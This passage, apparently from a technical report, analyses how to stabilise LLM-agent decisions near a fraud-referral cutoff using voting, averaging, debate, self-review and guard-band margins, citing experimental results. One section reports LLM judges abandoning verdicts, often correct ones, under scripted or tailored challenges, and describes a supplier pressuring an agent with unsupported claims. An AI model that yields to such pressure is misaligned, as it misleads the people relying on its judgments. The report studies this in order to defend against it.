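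Giving more weight to the runs in which the model seems more confident did not improve on a plain vote in two studies. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length, and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

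### What a vote discards

In a vote, an estimate of 0.81 counts exactly as much as one of 0.99. An average also uses the distance from the cutoff, and with bell-curve noise this makes it steadier. The table gives the flip rates for the case centred at 0.82, assuming independent runs:

| Runs per decision | Flip rate with a majority vote | Flip rate with an average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
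| 3 | 40% | 37% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 25 | 10% | 4% |

It takes 13 to 15 votes to match nine averaged estimates. This is the same disadvantage the median had against the mean, because voting on an odd number of estimates is the same as comparing their median with 0.80. More than half of the estimates reach that cutoff exactly when the middle one does.

The distances that voting discards can carry information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared LLM judges' most likely scores with the mean of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. The mean agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without first writing an explanation, the most likely scores of two answers tied in 17% of pairs, and the means picked the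 better answer in 72% of those ties. These results concern accuracy, not flips, but they fit the Prompt Lottery result that plain averages tracked human scores better than majorities did.

Voting and averaging can also lead to different decisions. Suppose that on 60% of runs the agent focuses on the suspicious invoice amounts and estimates 0.95, and on the other 40% it focuses on the supplier's clean record and estimates 0.60. With enough runs, voting will almost always lead to a referral. Averaging will too, but only narrowly, because the mean is 0.81 and the cutoff is 0.80. If the company raised the cutoff to 0.85, voting would still lead to a referral but averaging would not.

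Voting is steadier than averaging here. With a cutoff of 0.80, two nine-run votes reach different decisions 39% of the time, compared with 50% for two nine-run averages. It is steadier only because it doesn't account for how far the 0.60 estimates fall below the cutoff. The company's rule concerns the probability of fraud, and the mean is a more natural summary of that probability than a majority of runs above the cutoff.

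Voting is still the better choice in some situations. Like the median, it resists stray runs, and if these are common, a vote can even need fewer runs than an average to reach the same flip rate. And sometimes there is no number to average, as when a model returns only yes or no, or when an agent either deletes a message or refuses to. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0 and comparing the average with one half is just a majority vote. (Comparing it with 0.80 would be a supermajority rule, which is a kind of margin. The share of runs that vote yes is not the probability of fraud.)

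### How many votes are enough

Yagubyan's 50 repeated verdicts per question show how a majority vote becomes more stable as votes are added. For each number of votes, the analysis drew that many verdicts at random and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50, repeating this 500 times. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, 11 votes 95% and 20 votes 97%.

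These averages hide a large difference between questions. On the 14 steady questions, where less than 10% of runs went against the majority, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach just 90%, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. The paper's abstract reads as though 15 votes give 95% on these high-variance questions, but its results table gives 15 as the number for 90%. (Fifty verdicts drawn without repeats would always match the full set, so the draws must have allowed the same verdict more than once.)

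Putting a caseload's average minority share into the voting formula makes voting look more effective than it is. The minority share on the unsteady questions averages 23.6%, and if every question had exactly that share, 15 votes would find the majority about 99% of the time. But some of those questions split almost evenly, and on these 15 votes find the majority little more than half the time.

Two separate 11-vote majorities that each match the reference 95% of the time could still differ from each other on up to about 9.5% of questions, because they can depart from the reference on different occasions. The reference is only what the judge usually decides, although Yagubyan at one point counts every departure from it as an incorrect outcome. The paper recommends a first round of 5 to 10 votes to find the close questions, followed by 20 to 50 votes on those.

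### The batch experiment

The votes in that study came from separate calls. Many companies save money by putting dozens of items into one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. In an October 2026 experiment, Xie and Alanwar measured the effect of voting on verdicts produced this way.

The study used three tasks with 2,000 items each: judging whether online comments were harmful, grading students' short science answers, and rating Yelp reviews from one to five stars. Each verdict became a yes/no decision, such as whether an answer was correct. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded the items: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-3.3-8B and GLM-4-9B. They always chose the most likely token, so there was no random sampling. Each model graded every item alone, then in batches of 25, with each task's 2,000 items randomly divided into batches three times.

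Randomly regrouping the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Qwen3-4B, for example, marked a student's answer correct when it saw the answer alone, only partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third, and put at least 85% probability on its verdict each time. On the star ratings, which are easier, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and grading.

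Checking average accuracy would have missed most of this. When the five main models graded items in batches instead of one at a time, a standard measure of how well their verdicts separate positive from negative items (1 is perfect) changed by at most 0.033.

To test voting, Xie and Alanwar took two of the partitions and had the models grade every batch in nine different orders. They then took the majority over three, five or nine orders and counted how often the two partitions still led to different decisions:

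| Model and task | One order | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Share of flips left after 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harm | 13.3% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, grading | 12.9% | 9.7% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, harm | 14.1% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, grading | 12.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 55% |
| Gemma-4, harm | 12.4% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 57% |
| Gemma-4, grading | 11.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 60% |
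| Granite, harm | 14.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Granite, grading | 21.9% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 56% |
| GLM-4, harm | 18.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 54% |
| GLM-4, grading | 15.4% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 52% |

After a majority vote over three decisions, 71% to 76% of the flips remained. Five votes left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60% but took nine times as many model calls as a single decision. Averaging the models' probabilities for each verdict over the nine orders and then applying the cutoff did little better, leaving 49% to 60% of the flips.

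Under the square-root law, averaging nine independent estimates should leave only about a third of the flips. The actual reduction was smaller because the nine runs were not independent. The order of the items changed between runs, but each item kept the same 24 neighbours. Xie and Alanwar fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of order from the effect of neighbours. If the choice of neighbours had no effect, nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the flips and averaging would leave 34% to 37%. Because it does have an effect, even an unlimited number of reorderings would leave 4.5% to 8.9% of all items with different decisions in the two partitions.

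### Why votes cannot remove the effect of a shared context

A factor present in every run pushes every vote in the same direction. Suppose that text left over from an earlier task lowers the accounts agent's estimates by 0.04, so that the supplier's centre is 0.82 without the text and 0.78 with it. On single runs, the agent's decisions with and without the text differ 55% of the time. With nine votes on each side, they differ 73% of the time, because voting makes the agent refer the matter more consistently without the text and let it pass more consistently with it. As with a fixed wording, reruns with the text in place would not reveal the problem.

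Jury theory has a name for such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them common causes, and its examples include shared evidence, a shared way of thinking and even the heat in the room. Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out the consequence for a jury. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. The accounts agent's runs all read the same invoices, so no number of votes can correct for a forged one. (Votes from different models can share errors too.)

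In the batch experiment, both the texts of the other items and the models' earlier verdicts on them affected decisions. Editing a model's output partway through to replace only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of its decisions on the next item. Replacing only the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%.

Varying an item's neighbours between votes only partly reduces the difference between batched and solo decisions. Xie and Alanwar had each item graded in fifteen separate random batches and compared the majority decision with the model's decision on the item alone. A single batch differed from the solo decision on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, depending on the model and task, and on 16.0% overall. The majority of fifteen still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%, and on 12.6% overall. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed these rates by at most 0.7 percentage points. Every vote still came from a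 batch of 25 items, and batch size has an effect separate from that of the neighbours.

Part of this effect is a general shift in strictness. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches. After the researchers adjusted the batch cutoffs so that both methods gave the same number of positive decisions, the majority vote across fifteen batches still differed from the solo decision on 10.4% of items.

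The solo decision is not necessarily correct. With the same adjustment, a single batch differed from the majority of the other batches about as often as the solo decision did. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the fifteen-batch majority matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items, and in one of them, it matched on 83%. The experiment shows that a company that grades items in batches will get different decisions from one that grades them singly, and that voting will not remove the difference. The researchers recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt.

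When the context has only a few possible versions, the votes can cover all of them. To study position bias, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, asked LLM judges to choose between two candidates 12 times in each order. For 93.7% to 99.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, at least one order gave the same verdict all 12 times. A unanimous vote in one order is therefore weak evidence of a stable decision, since the other order may give mixed verdicts or even the opposite verdict every time. Their method asks once in each order and stops if one candidate is ahead. If they are tied, it asks again in both orders until the tie breaks or it reaches 24 calls. This used 81% fewer calls on average than always making 24, with about the same accuracy.

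## Deliberation: longer reasoning, self-review and debate between models

Deliberation adds reasoning before the result, in the hope of a better and steadier estimate, whereas averaging and voting combine the results of separate runs without changing how each run works. The accounts agent could reason for longer before stating a probability, criticise and revise its own answer, or debate other models, with each model reading the others' answers and revising its own.

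### Reasoning for longer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can ask for more by raising the effort level or the budget, the maximum number of reasoning tokens. After reasoning, the model states a probability, and ordinary code compares it with the threshold of 0.80.

A larger token budget does not always produce more reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave four reasoning models limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and logged how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens as the limit rose. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. A company that relies on longer reasoning should check how many tokens its model uses.

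Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how reasoning length relates to consistency. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is again the error that all runs share, and variance is the scatter between runs. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. One test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the first three models gave a probability for each option.

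On questions where a model reasoned for longer, more of its error came from variance. This could reflect difficulty, since models spend more tokens on hard questions. They also spend more on ambiguous ones. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.50 between reasoning length and how much people disagree about an item. To control for such differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues also split answers to the same question at the median length. The longer half was still markedly more incoherent, although about as accurate. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the variation, because a run that comes across conflicting evidence may both continue for longer and reach an unusual answer.

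Raising the reasoning budget is a better test than comparing naturally short and long answers, because the experimenter controls the budget. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence, the share of error due to variance, for every model except Sonnet 4. If total error and that share both fell, the variance must have fallen too. But the effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long answers. Averaging o4-mini's probabilities over several runs had a much larger effect, reducing variance by as much as the formula for independent estimates predicts.

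Other studies also find small or mixed effects:

- *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examined the numbers that models attach to probability words. Asking for an explanation usually made the numbers vary less between trials. For the word "possible", however, it made them vary much more in several frontier models that were almost perfectly repeatable on nearly every other word.
- *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated confidence with and without written reasoning. The averages for each question were nearly identical, so the reasoning hardly moved the centre.
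- *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof. Ten of 200 verdicts changed, the changes cancelled out, and the cost quadrupled. Ordinary noise between runs could explain ten changes. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, more effort raised agreement from 72% to 84%.
- *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that turning reasoning on barely changed how often five frontier models agreed with one another. It made three of them less inconsistent in their judgments across demographic groups, and none more so.

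On this evidence, asking a model to reason for longer probably makes its final probability slightly more stable, but less so than averaging a few runs would. The evidence is weak because the budget experiment used science questions and models from 2025, and none of these studies measured the standard deviation of an estimate like the fraud probability at several reasoning lengths.

There is also little evidence that longer reasoning removes bias. Kraishan used 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number that might pull the answer toward it. Across 12,350 calls, no model's bias reliably fell with longer reasoning. Telling models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced the pull on all five items that tested it, but with so few items this could be chance (p = 0.057). *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether seven frontier models'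 probabilities were consistent with the rules of probability, and the length of reasoning did not predict which ones were.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with lower bias in most models. But the extra reasoning may not have reduced the bias, because a first estimate on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold tended to lead to both longer reasoning and lower bias.

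### Reviewing its own answer

In self-review, the model answers the question, criticises its answer, and then revises it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studies the strict form, in which the model has no access to tools, correct answers or human comments. The accounts agent would estimate 0.83, look for weaknesses in its argument, and perhaps lower the estimate to 0.78.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that, on objective tasks, such a revision behaves much like generating the answer again, because the request to revise adds no information. If the same is true of the fraud estimate, the revised figure has the same standard deviation as the first, 0.05, and the flip rate for the case centred at 0.82 stays at 45%. Averaging the two estimates, instead of keeping only the revised one, would lower it to 41%.

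Self-review can also change many decisions for little net gain in accuracy. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models whether recommendations from a flawed simulation still held, and then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its 32 changes left it with only two more correct answers.

A review may work better in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from an outside source. This failure rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without a reasoning mode. A company could therefore start a new conversation with the agent and present the first assessment as somebody else's work.

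### Debate and the theorem of Choi and colleagues

A debate usually has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. Each agent receives the question, its own last answer and the other agents' answers and reasons, and then answers again.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Ordinary code combines the last answers, by a majority vote or, for probabilities, by a mean or median.

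The agents are often copies of one model. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a debate of this kind does not on average bring the agents closer to the truth. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself:

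new belief = (old weight of the answer + number of agents that gave it)/(old total weight + number of agents)

Suppose five copies of the accounts agent must choose between referring a matter and letting it pass. Each starts with weights of 6 for referring and 4 for letting it pass, so its belief in referring is 0.6. On average, three of the five will choose to refer, and the expected new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is again 0.6. Belief rises to 0.73 if all five choose to refer and falls to 0.4 if none does, but the expected change in every round is zero, whichever answer is correct. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Any gain in expected accuracy over a single agent must therefore come from the vote.

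The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as when identical copies all read one another. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, regardless of the arguments or confidence behind it, and that nothing else, such as checking the reasoning, affects the update.

Debate does not reduce flips under these assumptions either. In the example, a majority vote leads to a referral 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round, so the flip rate rises slightly, from 43% to 44%. Chance differences in one round carry over into the next, so agents in the same debate become more alike while separate debates diverge.

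The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. Choi and colleagues used five agents, seven benchmarks and nine versions of debate:

| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than voting on some tasks. On questions about professional medicine, Qwen scored at least 80.5% with all nine versions of debate, against 79.4% with the vote. Having agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer, raised Qwen's average to 76.3% at best, still just below the plain vote. Preventing agents from abandoning a correct answer raised it to about 83%, but that requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

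### How debate can do better than the theorem allows

Later work tries to improve debate by breaking one or more of these assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and train the model to be more confident when it is right and to take the other agents' confidence into account. Correct answers then tend to carry more weight, and the agents' beliefs drift toward the truth. The researchers also start the debate with more varied answers by sampling a large pool and choosing a subset with the most distinct answers. On six benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting.

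Varied starting answers help when there are many possible answers and the correct one might otherwise be missing. They help less with a yes/no decision, because both answers will often appear anyway in a near-cutoff case, and choosing for variety discards information about how often each one appeared.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a critique to the update. After reading the other answers, an agent also shifts its weights according to its own assessment of the arguments. If the critique gives the correct answer more than its current share of the weight, belief in that answer rises:

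expected rise in belief = advantage of the critique/(old total weight + weight added in this round)

The total weight grows every round, so the same advantage produces a smaller rise each time. The agents' answers also become more correlated, which makes the final vote less useful. This would explain why debate often helps in the first rounds and then stops. The researchers trained models to critique conflicting solutions to maths problems, whose answers a program can check. To do the same for fraud, a company would need many past cases in which it knew whether fraud had occurred.

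A debate can also beat the vote if the agents recognise a correct answer that only a minority gave. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out when this is worthwhile. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of cases, and on another 10% it is wrong although at least one agent is right. If debate rescues 40% of that 10%, it gains 4 percentage points. If it also overturns one in twenty of the correct votes, it loses 4 points, and the two effects cancel. (The full formula adds any cases in which the debate finds a correct answer that no agent had at the start.)

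In tests of Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, while a vote over 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, start a debate only when a lead model is unsure of its answer. They cite a competing theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting if at least one agent begins with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems hold in different cases, so a system should use debate only when another agent is likely to have something to add.

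Using different models is another way to break the symmetry. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested debate on probabilities, the kind of output the accounts agent gives. Groups of three models forecast 202 real-world questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised once. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what happened. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the same information, debate lowered the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, about 4%. With three copies of one model, the loss rose from 0.525 to 0.545, though this could be chance.

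### Why agreement after a debate is weaker evidence

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of debate from the effect of extra thinking. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers.

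The accuracy results cover questions with a known answer and a fixed set of options, where a program could read every agent's reply:

| Model | Gain in accuracy over the initial vote | Rise in unanimous wrong answers over reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 points (may be chance) | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |

Debate made the groups of models slightly more accurate, but it also made it clearly more likely that all the models in a group would be wrong. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

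Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer after a debate than before it. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, on a yes/no question. When they agree before talking, they are right 93% of the time, because three independent errors rarely coincide. If they debate and the minority always gives in, they will agree on every question but be right only 78% of the time, as often as the initial majority. The debate also removes the initial split, which would have shown that the case was close.

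Batra and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of voters, meaning how many independent voters would be as good at correcting errors. For three agents whose correctness has a correlation of ρ,

effective number = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

This is 3 when the agents' errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, it was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

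The reasons that agents write after changing their minds are weak evidence too. The researchers stopped agents just after they had read the other answers, before they wrote any reasoning, and made them choose. In 65% of the cases where Qwen went on to change its answer during debate, Qwen already chose the new answer at this point, compared with 22% during reflection. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. In many cases, the agents seem to have made their choice when they read the other answers, then written an argument to justify it.

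Agreement within one debate also does not mean that a second debate will reach the same decision. If three copies of the accounts agent always adopt their initial majority's decision, two debates on the case centred at 0.82 will differ about 40% of the time, as often as two three-run votes. If they settle on the average of their initial estimates, the flip rate is 37%, the same as for averaging them without a debate. A company that uses debate should keep the initial estimates, because their spread shows how close the case was.

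These models have at most about 10 billion parameters, and the study used one form of debate, so the numbers may differ for frontier models.

### What happens when someone disputes the verdict

Frontier models also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* had nine models judge an item, then sent them scripted challenges over ten turns that expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers had all disagreed. The study's headline range of 25% to 71% of verdicts changed matches the nine-model averages for yes/no tasks when the challenge was the claim about reviewers. The rate was lowest for judging toxic comments and highest for recognising AI-written text. Arguments that another model tailored to the conversation changed 62% to 91% of verdicts. Without any challenge, trivial changes such as repeating the question altered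 only 2% to 9%.

The share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower on an unfiltered sample from one of the datasets than on the difficult items selected for the study. It also varied widely between models. A single scripted challenge changed an average of 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Where the correct answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from it, as did 70% of those under the tailored arguments. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) helps explain why most changes were harmful. Challenges there overturned 54% of wrong verdicts and 45% of right ones, but 68% of the verdicts were right to begin with. Agreement with human preferences fell by as much as 20 percentage points when the challenges always opposed the original verdict, but by at most about 3 points when the researchers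 balanced which answer the challenges supported.

Deliberation can therefore add instability if it includes a challenge. An agent that is outvoted two to one in a debate receives a message much like the one about the three reviewers, except that the disagreement is real. A self-review prompt such as "Are you sure?" resembles the mild doubt, which changed 14% of yes/no verdicts on the first turn. The same doubt changed only 0.5% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, but the study counted only changes of two points or more. Asking for a probability may not offer the same protection, because an estimate of 0.81 needs to fall by just 0.02 to change the accounts agent's decision.

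Outsiders can exert this pressure too. If the agent reads the supplier's e-mails, the supplier might talk it out of a referral by repeatedly writing that three auditors have approved the invoices, without supplying any evidence. The company can limit this by recording an estimate before the agent reads such replies, and by allowing a new estimate only when a reply contains something the company can check, such as a delivery note or a signed contract.

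## Requiring a margin above the cutoff

Averaging, voting and deliberation all aim at a steadier estimate or a steadier decision. A margin leaves the estimate alone and raises the line it has to reach:

act only if estimate ≥ cutoff + margin

With a cutoff of 0.80 and a margin of 0.08, the accounts agent refers a matter only when its estimate is 0.88 or more. The rule works equally well on an average of several estimates, which needs a smaller margin because it varies less.

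### Guard bands in measurement

The idea comes from factories and laboratories, where inspectors use imperfect instruments to decide whether a part meets its specification. The main international guidance is JCGM 106, by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the version republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a ball bearing that is allowed to wobble by at most 2 micrometres. An inspector who accepts every bearing that measures 2 or less has up to a 50% chance of being wrong about one that measures almost exactly 2. To reduce the risk of selling bad bearings, the inspector can accept only those that measure 1.7 or less. The interval from 1.7 to 2 is called a *guard band*.

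A guard band can also protect people from being wrongly penalised. The guide's example is a police radar whose readings have a standard deviation of 2% of the speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, the police need a reading of at least 107 km/h. A fraud referral is more like the speeding ticket than the bearing, because there should be clear evidence that the case exceeds the limit before anyone acts.

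### Deriving the margin from the noise

Suppose the company wants the agent to refer a matter centred exactly at 0.80 on at most 5% of runs. The average of n independent estimates has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one estimate. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so

margin = 1.645 × σ/√n

With σ at 0.05, the margin is about 0.08 for one estimate, 0.03 for nine and 0.016 for twenty-five, so the agent refers matters at 0.882, 0.827 and 0.816 respectively. Matters centred below 0.80 reach these thresholds even less often.

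Dividing by √n is valid only when the estimates are independent. In the earlier example, the average of 25 samples of one wording had a standard deviation of 0.031, so it needs a margin of 0.051, three times the margin for 25 independent estimates. The multiplier must also be larger if the company knows σ only from a small pilot. In the guide's example of a test for a banned steroid, a laboratory estimates its noise from ten samples, so it uses a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645.

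### The flips move to the new line

A margin makes the agent consistent about matters centred at or just below 0.80, but it makes the agent less consistent about matters further up. The table compares single estimates with and without a margin of 0.082:

| Centre of the case | Runs that refer, no margin | Flip rate, no margin | Runs that refer, with margin | Flip rate, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
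| 0.78 | 34% | 45% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.82 | 66% | 45% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 27% | 26% | 38% |
| 0.88 | 95% | 10% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 4% | 64% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 91% | 16% |

The case centred at 0.88, which hardly flipped before, is now equally likely to land above or below the line. Adding a margin can also undo the benefit of averaging. For the case centred at 0.82, averaging 25 independent estimates lowers the flip rate to 4%, but a margin of 0.016 puts the line so close to 0.82 that the rate goes back up to 46%.

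Raising the cutoff reduces the number of flips across a caseload only if fewer cases lie near the new cutoff than near the old one. In the caseload described earlier, where estimates average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.25, high estimates are rare. Moving the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.882 cuts the share of decisions that flip from 1.2% to 0.6%. But referrals fall faster, from 2.3% of cases to 1.0%, so the share of referrals that a second run would not repeat rises slightly, from about 27% to 30%.

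### The price in missed cases

For every 10,000 matters in that caseload, about 206 have a centre of 0.80 or more. The table counts departures from the company's rule in both directions:

| Rule | Referred although centred below 0.80 | Not referred although centred at 0.80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate, no margin | 53 | 32 |
| One estimate, margin of 0.082 | 2 | 109 |
| Average of nine, no margin | 15 | 12 |
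| Average of nine, margin of 0.027 | 1 | 48 |

With one estimate, the margin prevents about 50 referrals that the rule does not call for, but the agent misses more than half of the matters it should refer. Averaging nine estimates reduces both kinds of error. Adding a margin to the average reduces unnecessary referrals but increases missed ones.

Manufacturing involves the same tradeoff. In one of OIML's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors from a machine are out of specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band leaves about one bad resistor among the 84 that pass, but 7 of the 16 rejects are good. In the ball bearing example, the guide's formula shows that 7.5% of all bearings made are good but rejected, though the guide wrongly describes this as 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection. Nearly two thirds of the bearings that fail are good.

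### When unequal costs justify a margin

A cutoff of 0.80 may already account for the harm of a false accusation. Suppose a wrong referral does harm W and a missed fraud does harm M. If the probability of fraud is p, referring the matter does less harm on average when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which means p is above W/(W + M). This fraction equals 0.80 if a wrong referral does four times as much harm as a missed fraud. A company that chose its cutoff this way and then adds a margin because false accusations are serious counts the same harm twice.

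Even then, noise justifies a small margin. Far fewer suppliers have a centre above 0.80 than below it, so an estimate of 0.80 more often comes from a centre below 0.80 with upward noise than from one above 0.80 with downward noise. In this caseload, 96% of the variance in estimates comes from real differences between matters, so the best guess at a matter's centre is 0.30 + 0.96 × (estimate − 0.30). That guess reaches 0.80 when the estimate is 0.821. Noise therefore justifies a margin of about 0.02 for a single estimate and 0.002 for an average of nine, much less than the 5% rule requires.

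The larger margin makes sense when the cutoff is a standard the company must meet before acting, such as a contract clause or a legal test. At an estimate of 0.882, the probability that the centre is 0.80 or more is about 89%. Waiting for that much assurance is worthwhile if wrongly referring a matter is about eight times as bad as wrongly passing one over. If passing over a matter were the worse error, the same reasoning could put the line below 0.80. The guide calls the choice "a business or policy decision", and the company can make it less consequential by sending matters between the two lines to a person.

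### Supermajority votes

Requiring more than a simple majority adds a margin to voting. The voting formula still applies, but the sum starts at the required number of votes. For a case centred at the cutoff, each of nine runs is equally likely to go either way, so if a referral requires at least eight votes, its chance is (9 + 1)/512, or 2%. If it requires only seven, the chance is 9%, so eight is the lowest requirement that keeps the chance under 5%.

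| Votes required out of nine | Centre 0.80 | Centre 0.82 | Centre 0.85 | Centre 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 9% | 35% | 84% | 99% |
| 8 | 2% | 13% | 57% | 92% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 2% | 21% | 60% |

If eight votes are required, the centre at which a case has an even chance of referral moves to about 0.846. As with ordinary majorities, voting uses the estimates less efficiently than averaging. The vote and an average of nine with a margin of 0.034 both refer a case centred at 0.80 on 2% of runs, but the average refers one centred at 0.85 on 83% of runs, compared with 57% for the vote.

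In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested stricter voting on 500 reports about heart patients. Copies of a small Llama model read each report and stated, among other things, how badly the mitral valve leaked. As the researchers required more agreement, the share of correct answers rose from 70% to 93%, but the system answered fewer questions. They also proved that a stricter requirement can never increase the number of questions answered correctly, because it only withholds answers. The accounts agent cannot abstain in this way. If a referral gets only seven votes, the agent keeps paying, which may be the wrong decision.

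*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) measured the downside of this default. Several models voted on whether maths questions were sound enough to keep in a dataset. When all three voters had to agree, 91.4% of the questions kept were sound, but the filter kept only 61.5% of the sound questions. When one vote was enough, about 78% of the questions kept were sound, and the filter kept 87.0% of the sound questions.

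### When the model gives only round figures

The margin formula assumes that an estimate can fall anywhere on the scale, but a model's confidence ratings can cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 94% of the time. Random sampling at temperature 1, tested on one dataset, lowered this only to 88%.

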